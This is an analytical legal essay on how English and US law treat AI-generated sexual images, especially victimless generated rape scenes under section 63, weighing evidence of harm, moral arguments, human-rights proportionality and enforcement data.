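The deepfake and sharing offences protect a particular person's control over sexual images of herself, so her consent matters. If a woman agrees to let her partner generate an intimate picture of her, he does not commit the creation offence. He may still be guilty under section 63 if the picture realistically shows her being raped, and her agreement is no defence to that offence.

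It is also an offence to ask someone to create a sexual deepfake of a person who has not consented to the request, even if nobody makes it. This suggests that the law is concerned with more than what pictures contain. The offender wrongs a real person by trying to have the picture made, whereas asking for an intimate picture of nobody in particular wrongs no identifiable person.

Other countries' deepfake laws usually have the same limit. Bailie notes that the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and Florida's law on altered sexual depictions both apply to forgeries of an "identifiable person". When she wrote in August 2026, the Scottish government had consulted on new creation offences and Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add some to a bill.

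Creating a sexual deepfake of a real colleague can be tried only by magistrates and carries a maximum of six months in prison under the Act's initial limit. Possessing a generated rape scene that shows nobody real carries up to three years. It is strange that the offence with an identifiable victim has the much lower maximum, even though the two offences cover different conduct and most intimate deepfakes do not portray rape.

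### Why the law on children goes further

Parliament has almost entirely dropped the requirement that an image of a child involve a real person. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers pseudo-photographs, which can be made "by computer-graphics or otherwise", according to the official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. A photorealistic generated image of an invented child is therefore in the same legal category as an altered photograph of a real one. The 1978 Act also covers tracings and other images derived from all or part of a photograph, even if they no longer look like one.

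The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* covers much of what remained by making it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland, to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must be pornographic and obscene, as under section 63, and must either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or portray one of several sexual acts. But it need not be realistic, and the Act expressly includes "an imaginary child". The person shown is treated as a child if the main impression is that they are under 18. In a case about the forfeiture of such images, the High Court judge Mrs Justice Cutts (2019) described them as "specifically not photographs of actual children". CPS guidance mentions cartoons and manga as well as computer-generated images.

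Parliament made a similar distinction in 2026 when it legislated against certain AI tools. In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making abuse images of imaginary children, whereas its section on adults, *Purported intimate image generators*, refers to intimate images "of a person".

One reason for the difference is consent. An adult can agree to have sex, to act out a rape and to be filmed, so a realistic picture of an adult may have been made with the consent of everyone in it. That is why section 66 gives performers a defence. A young child cannot agree to any of this, and the 2009 Act has no participant defence. A child's inability to consent is a good reason to be stricter about photographs, but it does not explain why the law covers drawings of imaginary children, which can be made without involving a real child.

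Another reason is that a supposedly invented child may be based on a real one. The government's 2026 factsheet on child sexual abuse material warns that models adapted to produce it generate lifelike images that often contain "the likeness of real children". Investigators also have to find out which photorealistic images show children who need help, and young children are less able than most adults to report abuse. Both concerns apply to some extent to images of adults, but not to cartoons.

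Ministers justified the ban on drawings mainly by what people might do after seeing them. *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography*, by the law professor Suzanne Ost, traces the offence to a 2007 Home Office consultation. Officials suggested that abusers could use such images to groom children and that the images could reinforce an abuser's existing feelings, but they admitted that they knew of no specific research linking the images to offences against children. The government proposed a maximum sentence of three years, compared with five for photographs, because it accepted that photographs did more harm to children.

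The Home Office made a similar argument in April 2026 for the offence covering pornography that shows people who are, or are pretending to be, under 16. It relied on protecting morals and preventing crime, and acknowledged "limited evidence" that watching such pornography could lead directly to child abuse. The offence applies only if the people look real, so it is narrower than the law Parliament passed on drawings of children.

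Ost starts from the principle that the state should punish only conduct that harms others. She supports punishing people who make, distribute or possess images that depict real abuse or a recognisable child. She would also punish making and distributing wholly invented images, because that spreads harmful attitudes towards children. But she finds it extremely difficult to justify punishing someone who merely possesses them. Her distinction matters for section 63, which criminalises possession and makes no exception for people who exist only in the picture. If punishing possession is hard to justify even when the image shows an imaginary child, the law on children is weak support for punishing it when the image shows an imaginary adult, and any justification needs reasons that apply to adults.

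### Which generated images are victimless

For judging section 63, a generated image has no real victim if nobody was assaulted to make it and it shows no real person whom others could recognise. This definition excludes deepfakes, blends in which one person is still recognisable, altered footage of a performer's body and near-copies of recorded assaults. It includes images from a model whose training data contained abuse, unless they reproduce some of that abuse. An image that accidentally resembles a real woman also has no victim until someone connects it with her. The definition also covers an image that resembles nobody but later circulates under a real woman's name, although whoever attaches the name has wronged her. It leaves open whether an image does harm later.

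A user who asks for a rape scene without naming anyone or supplying a photograph will nearly always get an image with no real victim in this sense. The user is best placed to know this, because other people may not be able to tell from the picture alone whether the woman is invented.

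## Arguments for and against punishing such images, and the evidence of harm

If making an image hurt nobody and it shows nobody recognisable, any reason for punishing its owner has to lie in its later effects or in something wrong with enjoying it. *Criminalising the Possession of Extreme Pornography* (Easton, 2011) quotes the government's two reasons for the original possession offence from the official notes. The first was to protect people from taking part in degrading activities, which does not apply to a picture of people who do not exist. The second, which applied "irrespective of how these images were made", was that viewing them could desensitise people to such acts and that a ban would signal that the acts were unacceptable.

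Ministers were inconsistent about the harm they wanted to prevent. In *Criminalising Extreme Pornography*, McGlynn and Rackley (2009) describe how the government first cited the material's effect on attitudes across society. When critics demanded proof of harm, it claimed instead that the material made some viewers dangerous, and finally it called the material vile. Disgust is a weak basis for a prison sentence, since many people once felt it about gay sex. The claims about dangerous viewers and attitudes across society are more serious.

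### Whether viewers become more likely to offend

The argument that such images lead to sexual violence has three premises:

1. Watching realistic images of rape makes some viewers more likely to commit sexual violence.
2. Punishing possession reduces how much of this material they watch.
3. The violence this prevents is serious enough to justify restricting all the other people who watch.

Most of the research is about the first premise. In 2007 the Ministry of Justice published a rapid evidence assessment, a quick review of existing studies, by Catherine Itzin, Ann Taket and Liz Kelly. Nick Cowen, a political economist who opposes the ban, describes its methods in *Nothing to Hide*, a paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Cowen, the reviewers combined five meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, with 32 other studies. They reported "some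 harmful effects from extreme pornography on some who access it", including a higher risk of developing pro-rape attitudes and of committing sexual offences. They found that men with a history of aggression were more susceptible.

Some of that evidence came from laboratory experiments. In a typical one, researchers randomly assign male students to watch violent pornography or something neutral. They then let each student punish a stranger who has insulted him, for instance with what he believes are electric shocks. Because the assignment is random, the experiment can show that the film caused a difference in behaviour. Mike Allen and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in 1995 and found an average correlation of about 0.13 between watching pornography and aggression, and about 0.22 if the pornography was violent. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

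Those effects are small, and giving a stranger a stronger shock a few minutes after a film is very different from committing rape. Cowen adds that people outside a laboratory choose what they watch and usually watch it for sexual release, so pornography may affect them differently from students who watch what a researcher gives them.

Surveys can cover actual sexual aggression, but they are worse at showing cause. Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus pooled 22 surveys of general populations from seven countries in 2015 and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between using pornography and being sexually aggressive. Squaring that figure shows that the two have about 8% of their variation in common. Aggressive men might seek out more pornography, or something else, such as a violent upbringing, might lead to both.

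Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley were more sceptical in a 2020 meta-analysis of experiments, surveys and population studies. They found no convincing link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. Studies that followed the same people over time gave particularly weak evidence, and better-designed studies tended to find less evidence of a link. Ferguson and Hartley could not tell whether violent pornography made men aggressive or aggressive men preferred it. The two meta-analyses therefore disagree more about what the correlation for violent material means than about whether it exists.

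Cowen prefers evidence from whole populations. He points out that women's estimated annual risk of sexual assault in England and Wales fell from about one in twenty in 2006 to just over one in fifty in 2014, as internet access spread. The criminologist Berl Kutchinsky found that rape had not increased more than non-sexual violence in any of four countries where pornography had become plentiful. In Japan, where violent themes are popular in pornography, Milton Diamond and Ayako Uchiyama found that sexual crime fell sharply as pornography became more available.

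Many other things changed over the same years, including policing and women's economic position, and Cowen himself suggests these may explain the British decline. The same crime survey's estimates rose again after 2014. The 2007 reviewers had excluded population studies because of the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a pattern across a population also holds for individuals. A country's rape rate could fall even if pornography made a few men more dangerous. Cowen accepts this concern as reasonable but calls the exclusion a double standard, because the studies the reviewers included also had serious weaknesses.

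The economist Winai Wongsurawat tried harder to isolate cause, using American data from the 1990s, when private mailboxes let people order pornography discreetly. He used the availability of mailboxes to estimate how rape rates changed when people bought more pornography because it was easier to get. The apparent link between pornography and rape then turned negative, so easier access went with fewer rapes. This method works only if mailboxes had no other connection with rape rates, which is hard to guarantee because places with many mailboxes may differ from other places in several ways. The study also concerns pornography in general, not images of rape.

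All of this research could easily miss a small effect. Cowen estimates that around 930,000 men in the UK may be interested in pornographic depictions of non-consensual sex. Suppose, for illustration, that watching it raised each man's chance of committing a sexual assault in a given year from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. That would mean 186 more assaults a year, which would be a serious harm but too few to notice in national figures that run to hundreds of thousands. However, a possession offence applies to all the men who watch such images, and in this example the images would lead to an additional assault by only about two in every 10,000 of them each year.

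Supporters can reply that the law often restricts many people because a few are dangerous, as it does with guns. The comparison helps only if the restriction works, and there is little evidence that a possession offence reduces viewing. In its 2014 impact assessment, the Ministry of Justice relied on the 2007 review and concluded that the benefits of adding the rape category "may not be immediately obvious, or indeed measurable". It hoped the change would take such images out of circulation, but it did not estimate how many fewer people would watch them. AI image generators make a reduction even less likely, because a user can make a new picture at home without finding a supplier.

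More recent British work has not settled whether viewing such material causes violence. The government published Baroness Bertin's review of pornography in February 2025. She made 32 recommendations, including a ban on strangulation pornography and a rule that websites should not carry material the BBFC would refuse to classify on disc. Her review drew on existing research and on the views of police, charities and the industry. It is useful evidence of what is online and what worries people who deal with its effects, but it did not newly test whether viewing causes violence. Revealing Reality surveyed pornography users for the BBFC in the same year, but that survey is evidence of what users think about regulation, not of the effects of viewing.

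The studies of viewers all predate photorealistic image generators. They fit the rape category better than the rest of section 63 because, as McGlynn and Rackley point out, researchers on violent pornography have nearly always used images of rape. If such a film affects viewers through what they see, a generated film that looks the same should have much the same effect. Knowing that nobody suffered might weaken the effect, but a generator also lets users choose every detail and ask for a more extreme version, which might strengthen it. Researchers could test whether that knowledge matters by showing the same footage to two groups and telling only one of them that software had made it.

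### Cultural harm

In *Why Criminalise the Possession of Rape Pornography?*, McGlynn and Rackley argue that the existence and use of rape pornography cause cultural harm by contributing to a society that fails to take sexual violence seriously. They do not rely on the claim that viewers go on to commit rape. In their 2014 briefing for the parliamentary debates, they call arguments about direct causal links "over-simplistic".

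Their argument starts from the content of the material, which presents forced sex as exciting and sometimes presents the victim as enjoying it. They say that when a society tolerates many such images, more people come to believe that women secretly want to be forced, or that a refusal does not really count. Some of those people will be jurors, police officers or friends in whom a victim confides. On this view, women suffer even if no particular viewer commits an assault, because men who do assault women are more likely to get away with it. The argument's conclusion is that the state may use the criminal law against material that contributes to this.

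In 2011, Rape Crisis South London examined the 50 most prominent free websites for rape pornography. It reported that every victim was female, that 71% showed visible distress, and that 78% of the sites advertised rapes of girls under 18. McGlynn and Rackley note that many such sites present staged rapes as real.

The second step is harder to prove. In 2010, Gert Martin Hald, Neil Malamuth and Carlin Yuen pooled surveys of men and found a correlation of 0.18 between using pornography and attitudes that support violence against women, which rose to 0.24 for sexually violent pornography. The argument predicts this association, but men who already hold these attitudes may simply enjoy such films more. Researchers also cannot compare a society that has rape pornography with an otherwise identical one without it. McGlynn and Rackley would probably say that this makes proof of a direct causal link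 the wrong test. That is fair for a social theory, but a prison sentence is harder to defend without such proof.

Cowen objects mainly to the remedy. He argues that a ban can change attitudes by sending a message only if people receive the message and understand it. Few people notice when Parliament creates an offence, and those who do may misunderstand one as complicated as section 63. They might conclude that pornography is to blame for rape and that rapists are less responsible for it, or that the state wants to punish people with unusual sexual tastes.

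McGlynn and Rackley could answer that a law affects culture not only through public awareness of its text but also by giving campaigners something to cite and websites a reason to remove material. But both effects depend mostly on controlling publication. A man who generates a picture, tells nobody and deletes it a week later has very little effect on anyone's attitudes except his own, and he has not paid a producer to make more. His picture affects the culture only in combination with many similar pictures.

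The argument about culture applies to generated images, since viewers can absorb an attitude from a picture whether or not a camera made it. But it is a better argument for controlling sharing than possession. It also does not match the wording of section 63 well. A popular cartoon might make rape seem amusing to millions of people without meeting the real-person test, while a photorealistic image that only one person sees can lead to prison.

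McGlynn and Rackley wanted the existing offence changed to target material that glorifies sexual violence, and they objected to its wording about disgust and obscenity. In 2014 they also proposed a wider defence for people who take part in consensual acts and a defence for works that serve the public good. In 2009 they had hoped that sentencing guidelines would distinguish images of real violence from staged ones. By the same reasoning, a court would treat someone who possesses a wholly AI-generated image more leniently than someone who possesses a recording of a real assault.

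In a related argument about dignity, Easton says the state may discourage the celebration of violence because it should respect the equal worth of everyone, including the people who enjoy such material. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in *R v Butler* (1992), when it held that degrading pornography conflicts with equality and dignity. Easton calls her position "benign perfectionism", meaning that the law promotes a good way of living without condemning the individuals who fall short of it. However, imprisoning someone for keeping a generated picture may still amount to condemning him.

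### The wrong of enjoying simulated rape

Some people think it is wrong to take sexual pleasure in a simulated rape even if it never affects anyone else. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, the legal philosopher John Danaher examines this view by asking whether the state should criminalise sex with an imagined robot that imitates human refusal. He assumes that the robot has no moral status, so nobody can wrong it, and that using it makes the user neither more nor less likely to attack a person.

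Danaher's argument has two premises. The first is that the criminal law may properly regulate some morally wrong conduct even if it has no harmful effects on others. The second is that simulating rape with a robot is this kind of wrong. If both are true, the state has a reason to regulate such simulations. Danaher calls his case tentative and accepts that other considerations could outweigh it. He deliberately writes "regulate" because the criminal law might respond without harsh punishment.

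In *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, a later summary of the article, Danaher argues that the conduct might be wrong because a man who enjoys the simulation either wants the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what his act means in a society where men rape women. The same might be true of a man who asks for a photorealistic picture of a rape and uses it for arousal.

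Mulert (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that the simulation is wrong because it disrespects real people by turning their suffering into a source of pleasure. She imagines someone who uses such a robot alone on a desert island and dies there. Many people would still think he had done something wrong, although he could not have affected anyone else. If so, their objection cannot depend on what he might do next or how he might influence the culture.

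Intuitions of this kind are not always consistent. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck described the "gamer's dilemma". *The Gamer's Dilemma* (Danaher, 2014) summarises it as the puzzle that most people accept virtual murder in video games but not virtual child abuse, although neither harms an actual person. Aeon's *Brutality is common in video games, but not sexual violence. Why?* (2018) applies the same puzzle to sexual violence. If virtual killing is acceptable because it has no victim, virtual rape should be acceptable for the same reason. People who play shooting games but reject that conclusion need another justification for virtual killing.

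One possible way to distinguish these pictures from violent games is by what the user enjoys. Someone who shoots an enemy in a game usually wants to win, and would like the game nearly as much with paintballs, whereas someone who uses a picture of a rape for arousal seems to enjoy the rape itself. But some players enjoy the gore, and people who fantasise about rape often do not want a real one. The distinction may show that some uses of such pictures are worse than some uses of violent games, but it does not justify a rule covering everyone who owns such a picture.

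Fantasies of being the victim are the hardest case for Danaher's argument, because it is difficult to say what contempt for women a woman expresses when she generates a scene in which she imagines herself as the victim. Danaher concentrates on male users, and says in a footnote that he will ignore robots for women who fantasise about being raped because these do not seem to raise an issue for the criminal law. Section 63 makes no such exception, so the woman commits the same offence as a man who imagines himself as the attacker.

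Acting out a rape also differs from looking at a picture of one. Mulert expressly excludes viewing depictions because she is interested in what people do in a simulation. Using an image generator falls somewhere between the two. The user decides what will happen and may revise the request until the picture is right, which is more active than finding a film. But unlike the owner of Danaher's robot, the user does not physically perform the act.

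Liberals reject the first premise as well. They can agree that enjoying such a picture reveals a bad character and still deny that the state should punish bad character expressed in private. Danaher expects evidence about the wider effects of simulated rape to be ambiguous, and suggests that this uncertainty might favour a ban. For a liberal, it counts against a ban, because the state should have to show that conduct is harmful before it sends people to prison.

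Danaher's argument is the only one of the four that would apply fully to a picture seen only by its maker. Its drawback is that it would apply almost as well to drawings and written stories, which section 63 does not cover.

### Stopping owners of real recordings from calling them fakes

The remaining argument for banning photorealistic generated images as well as recordings of real assaults is practical. The two are so hard to tell apart that, if only the recordings were illegal, their owners could claim to have thought they were fakes.

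The government used a version of this argument long before image generators existed. When peers tried in 2008 to limit section 63 to recordings of actual offences, the government replied that this would make the offence "unworkable" (quoted in McGlynn and Bows, 2019, *Possessing Extreme Pornography*). Now that images can be generated, police applying such a limit would also have to find out whether an image showed real performers before asking whether they had consented.

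The obvious objection is that the state would be imprisoning people who have done nothing harmful because doing so makes it easier to convict others. A milder law could allow generated images but require the owner to prove that an image was generated. English law already puts a burden of this kind on performers who rely on the participant defence. A user who had kept the generator's settings, the request and the starting noise could often meet this burden by recreating the image in front of an expert, since the same inputs will usually produce the same picture.

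Such a defence would be imperfect. A user who downloaded a generated picture from a website would not have the details needed to recreate it, and an online service might change its model, making recreation impossible. Someone could also use a generator to slightly alter a recording of a real assault, then present the settings as proof of innocence. To prevent this, a court would have to require the recreation to start from a written request alone. Even so, the defence would protect some people who had hurt nobody, and supporters of a total ban need to explain why it would not be good enough.

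This argument is strongest when the maker filmed nobody, because convincing fakes create the problem. It also explains the real-person test better than the other arguments do. Nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording of an assault, so convicting the owners of recordings doesn't require banning cartoons. But the argument can't explain why the maximum sentence for a generated image should be as high as for a recorded one. If the only reason to punish owners of generated images is to make owners of recordings easier to catch, the owners of generated images deserve much lighter sentences.

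### The liberal case and people with rape fantasies

Cowen begins his positive case with how common such fantasies are. He cites a 2007 survey of 19,000 British adults, in which 29% said they fantasised about a dominant or aggressive role in sex and 33% about a submissive one. Some 4% fantasised about violence towards someone else and 6% about violence towards themselves. He estimates that 930,000 men and 640,000 women have an interest in depictions of non-consensual sex, and he knows of no evidence that any of them pose a particular risk.

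These estimates are rough, since a person who enjoys a submissive fantasy may have no interest in pornography about rape. But the campaign group Backlash reached a similar conclusion in its 2014 evidence to Parliament, warning that the rape category could criminalise more than a million otherwise law-abiding people. It expected most of the images affected to be fantasy and fiction.

The law can harm those people even without a prison sentence. Cowen describes how exposing someone's private fantasies in court can be destructive even if the jury acquits. He compares the possession offence with the pre-1967 ban on gay sex, which became known as a blackmailer's charter because anyone who discovered a man's secret could threaten to reveal it. He thinks people in public life are especially vulnerable. The comparison is imperfect, because gay men were punished for relationships and not for pictures,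 but a law against something common and secret does give anyone who finds out power over the person who broke it.

McGlynn and Rackley answer that women have freedoms too. They argue that a society that condones extreme pornography may discourage women from speaking, and that sexual violence invades women's privacy far more seriously than a police search invades the privacy of someone who owns such images. This reply would be powerful if privately held images were clearly linked to violence. Without a clear link, punishing possession imposes a certain loss on the owner for an uncertain benefit to others.

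Mulert's work is relevant to a different part of the liberal case. Many couples act out rape fantasies by agreement, and she argues that this can be permissible even though using a robot for the same purpose is not. The couple negotiate limits beforehand, agree on a safe word that stops the scene at once, and look after each other afterwards. Their relationship affirms the consent they are pretending to violate. The makers of *No Mercy*, a 2025 video game about rape that was banned in the UK, Australia and Canada, defended it by comparing players with such couples. Mulert rejects the comparison because someone playing alone does not negotiate with anyone.

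She may be right about the ethics, but on safety her reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Precautions such as safe words exist because a real person could get hurt. A woman who explores a fantasy with an image generator doesn't need a safe word, since no partner can ignore her limits. Yet the participant defence could protect her only if she acted the scene out and filmed it, which is riskier.

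Cowen would exempt images that adults create through consensual activities if Parliament did not repeal the offence. Read literally, this would not help the owner of an AI-generated image, because no activity took place, but the reason for the exemption plainly applies to such images too.

### Whether generated images replace harmful ones

Generated images might even prevent suffering. If people who want pornography about rape can get a convincing version from software, fewer of them may look for recordings of real assaults, and fewer producers may pressure performers into painful scenes. The United States Supreme Court reasoned similarly about images of children in *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority thought that computer-made pictures indistinguishable from real ones would drive the real ones from the market, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing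 children when a fictional image would do.

Whether viewers would accept generated images as a substitute depends on what they want. Some may care only about how a scene looks, and could switch to generated images with no loss. Others want to believe that the victim's fear is genuine, which is presumably why some websites present staged rapes as real. For these viewers, a picture they know to be fictional is a poor substitute. If fakes became plentiful, authenticated recordings might become more valuable.

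Generated images could also add to demand instead of replacing it, if people try them out of curiosity and then look for more. If they do replace other material, it might be the work of willing performers, who would lose income without anybody being saved from harm.

The population studies that Cowen cites examine whether places with more pornography have less rape, so they cannot settle the substitution argument, which is about whether one kind of pornography displaces another. To test that argument, researchers would need to know whether people who start generating such images then watch fewer recordings and staged films. The makers of a generator could see what people generate with it but not what they watch elsewhere.

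The present law gives viewers no incentive to switch from real footage to generated images, because the maximum sentence is the same for a generated scene as for a film of an actual rape. If Parliament thought such a switch at all likely, a lower maximum for generated images would be a precaution with little downside.

### Proportionality and human rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 brings these arguments into British courts. It gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive ideas, in Article 10. Neither right is absolute. The state may restrict both to prevent crime, to protect morals or to protect the rights of others, as long as the restriction is proportionate. British courts usually ask four questions:

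- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure have a rational connection with that aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it nearly as well?
- Do the benefits outweigh the effect on the people whose rights it limits?

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, considered the rape category in June 2014. In *Action against extreme pornography welcome* (2014), the committee called the clause a proportionate restriction on individual rights and also "human rights enhancing", because of the evidence of cultural harm. A restriction can enhance human rights if the state has a duty to protect women from violence as well as a duty to leave owners of pornography alone. The committee's chair, Hywel Francis, said that such pornography contributes to a culture that condones violence against women.

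The committee's support matters politically, but it is not independent evidence of cultural harm. McGlynn and Bows report that the committee cited and endorsed evidence from McGlynn and Rackley. It also reached its view in 2014, when supporters could still defend the law as protecting performers.

If someone who had generated an image for private use challenged the law, protecting performers could no longer count as an aim. Preventing sexual violence and protecting women's equality would remain important aims. The rational connection between the law and those aims would be weaker, though a court might accept that Parliament could act on suggestive evidence when proof was impossible. Judges have generally given legislators discretion on questions of sexual morality. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the seizure of a schoolbook with a frank section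 on sex because it considered national authorities better placed to decide what their own country's morals required.

The government would find it harder to show that no less intrusive measure would work. Parliament could punish people who publish generated images and leave private possession alone. It could also let owners defend themselves by proving that no real person was involved, or set a lower maximum sentence. The government's best answer would be that recordings of real assaults are hard to recognise, whether they are on a private hard drive or a website. A British court would probably uphold the offence on that basis and deal with any unfairness in a particular case by passing a light sentence.

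### The American cases

US law largely accepts the liberal argument on private possession. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v California* (1973), material is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, and it also depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. A realistic pornographic scene of rape might well be obscene, in which case the government can punish its sale. But since *Stanley v Georgia* (1969), the government has not been able to punish an adult for keeping obscene material at home.

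The Court made an exception for photographs of child abuse in *Osborne v Ohio* (1990), because making them harms real children. In *Ashcroft* it refused to treat computer-made images of imaginary children the same way. Congress had argued that such images might encourage abusers, and that they made it harder to prosecute people with real images, who could claim theirs were fake. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that the government may not ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, or suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

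In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these cases to an image generator in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, of using Stable Diffusion to create photorealistic sexual images of young children and of sending such material to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge had dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home but kept the charges of producing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, and the appeals court unanimously upheld its dismissal.

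The judges were uncomfortable with the result. They noted that the Supreme Court had decided *Ashcroft* nearly 25 years earlier, when today's image generators were probably unimaginable, but said they were not free to change the limits it set. The child-protection group PACT reports that the judge who wrote the opinion also wrote a separate one, which a colleague joined, asking the Supreme Court for new guidance. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, PACT supports that request because prosecutors can no longer easily tell generated images from recordings of abuse. In November, the free-speech scholar Clay Calvert also called for the Court to clarify the law (*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, 2026).

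A man in Wisconsin who generates a photorealistic rape scene between two invented adults and keeps it at home therefore has a constitutional defence to a possession charge, while a man in Leeds could go to prison for doing the same. A new Supreme Court ruling on images of children would not necessarily remove that defence. The justices could extend the *Osborne* exception to generated images because investigators need to find real children, and still leave *Stanley* in place for images of adults.

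## How the possession offences have been enforced

People who possess rape pornography in England and Wales are unlikely to be caught. Police do not usually look for it, and the Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted only 53 cases in the first three years after Parliament banned possessing it.

### Prosecutions and convictions

Before the extreme pornography offence took effect in 2009, the government expected about 30 prosecutions a year. According to McGlynn and Bows, the CPS counted 1,165 in 2010–11, 1,929 in 2016–17 and 1,542 in 2017–18. Critics often cite this gap as evidence that the law went much further than Parliament intended. Index on Censorship, for example, contrasted the forecast with the more than 1,300 people prosecuted in 2012–13.

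The gap is smaller than it looks, because the CPS counts each offence separately, so a man who faces five charges can appear in the figures five times. Antoniou and Akrivos (2017), in *Prosecutions, Convictions and Sentencing*, add that the figures do not show how any case ended. The Ministry of Justice counts each defendant once, under the most serious offence. On that basis Cowen found slightly fewer than 200 cases a year from 2011 to 2014, including cautions and some cases about other obscene material. This method leaves out anyone whose main offence was a more serious one, so the number of people probably lies between the two counts. Even the lower count is several times the forecast. Using a ministry estimate of £10,000 per case, Cowen put the annual cost at around £2 million, excluding police time.

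Courts convicted far fewer people than the CPS figures might suggest. McGlynn and Bows cite 405 defendants found guilty between 2009 and 2014, about 68 a year. Corvid (2014), in *Why a woman having sex with a fake tiger shows...*, gave a figure of over 5,000 convictions, probably by adding up charges.

The Ministry of Justice's *Sexual Offences* (2025), a written answer in the House of Lords, gives more recent figures, but only for images of sexual acts with animals. The ministry counted 65 prosecutions and 67 convictions in the year to June 2025. Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because some cases start in one year and finish in the next. Over five years there were 297 prosecutions for these images but only seven for sexual activity with an animal. Proving that someone has a file on his phone is much easier than finding whoever committed the act it shows, who may be in another country.

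None of these figures includes Scotland. McGlynn and Bows left it out because its law differs and took effect at a different time. The Scottish Government answered a request for figures from 2013 onwards with a spreadsheet of people prosecuted and convicted in Scotland (*Charges in relation to possession of extreme pornography*, 2017).

### Which images lead to charges

McGlynn and Bows sent freedom of information requests to 44 police forces in England and Wales to find out what the images showed. Thirty-three forces answered in full, covering the two years from April 2015, which were almost exactly the first two years of the rape category.

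| What the image showed | Incidents recorded | Incidents charged | Share charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual acts with animals | 515 | 366 | 71% |
| Serious injury | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| A threat to life | 29 | 23 | 79% |
| Rape or other non-consensual penetration | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Sexual acts with a corpse | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 591 | 420 | 71% |

Images involving animals accounted for 87% of the charges, and rape pornography for about 1%. The share involving animals had hardly changed since the law's early years. Antoniou and Akrivos report that such images accounted for 1,922 of 2,236 offences up to November 2011, or 86%.

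The CPS counted more rape-pornography cases than the police forces did, with three in the first year, 24 in the second and 26 in the third. Its figures cover all of England and Wales and probably include several charges against some defendants. But the 26 cases in 2017–18 were only 1.7% of all extreme pornography prosecutions. Baroness Thornton's warning in 2014 that there might be no prosecutions after five years was nearly right.

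A shortage of material does not explain the low enforcement numbers. McGlynn and Bows cite research that found labels referring to forced or coerced sex on about 2% of the content on the front pages of mainstream pornography sites. A label does not prove that a video meets the conditions of section 63, but these sites are so large that even a small share of their content would be a lot of material.

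McGlynn and Bows think the main reason is that rape is harder to identify. Police officers can recognise an animal at a glance, but they have to interpret a scene to decide whether it portrays non-consent. English law has no express rule on using the material's description to decide this. Prosecutors have also based some decisions on the police's written summaries, which can lack detail.

They also suggest, without direct evidence, that police and prosecutors may pursue only recordings of actual rapes, although the law also covers staged ones. If they are right, officers who realise that a picture came from an image generator may take no further action, even though section 63 appears to cover it.

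### How cases begin

When the offence came into force, police guidance was that officers should act if they came across the images but not search for offenders. Antoniou and Akrivos examined 16 cases, and McGlynn and Bows report that every one began with a chance discovery. Most often, officers found the images while carrying out a search warrant for something else. Other discoveries followed a tip-off or a routine visit to a registered sex offender. In 11 of the 16 cases, the defendant also faced charges over indecent images of children.

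Police data suggest that possession cases often, but not always, involve other offences. Of 121 cases with usable information, 78 involved another recorded offence and 43 did not. Some of the 43 may have come from more active policing. In others, the police may have suspected another offence but failed to prove it.

The solicitor Myles Jackman describes cases of this second kind in his foreword to Cowen's paper. Police seized his clients' phones over unrelated allegations, dropped them, and then charged the clients over pictures other people had sent to a WhatsApp group. He calls this a "consolation prize" offence. He also mentions two professionals who received criminal records for unsolicited images, although the judge thought they were barely to blame. Jackman is a defence lawyer and campaigner, so he is more likely to hear about the cases that go wrong.

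Police discover many crimes by chance, including drug possession, and nobody would expect them to ignore what they find. But this is more unfair when nearly everyone who breaks a law escapes prosecution and the few who are caught are not the most harmful. If Cowen is right that 930,000 men in the UK are interested in depictions of non-consensual sex, there was one prosecution in 2017–18 for roughly every 36,000 of them. Many of those men will never have kept an illegal image, so the risk is higher for a man who has, but it is still very small unless the police have another reason to take his phone.

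Such a small risk is unlikely to deter many people. McGlynn and Bows accept that if the rape category changes behaviour, it will do so by expressing condemnation rather than through prosecutions. Nearly all the people charged in their study were male, and 21 were under 16.

Chance discovery also affects how the law develops. Cowen says most defendants want to plead guilty with as little publicity as possible, so courts rarely have to decide what the offence covers. The few contested cases are therefore useful evidence of how the offence works.

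### The tiger case

Andrew Holland, from near Wrexham in Wales, was the first defendant to contest an extreme pornography charge, according to The Register's *Extreme porn law on the ropes* (2010). In summer 2009, police searched his home after a tip-off about indecent images of children. They found none, but they found two other clips, one of which appeared to show a woman having sex with a tiger. Holland said he had received both clips as jokes.

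The CPS charged the defendant without having listened to the soundtrack. Prosecutors dropped the charge after they played it and heard the tiger tell the camera, "That beats doing adverts for a living." Corvid describes the tiger as a man in a costume, while Green (2012), in *An "extreme" prosecution?*, calls it computer-generated. The difference did not matter, because section 63 requires that a reasonable person would think the animal was real.

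The prosecutors were right to judge the clip by its appearance, as the law requires, but they had seen only part of the evidence. The soundtrack of a generated video could contain a similar giveaway. However, no court had to rule on whether the clip's soundtrack counted, so the case sets no precedent.

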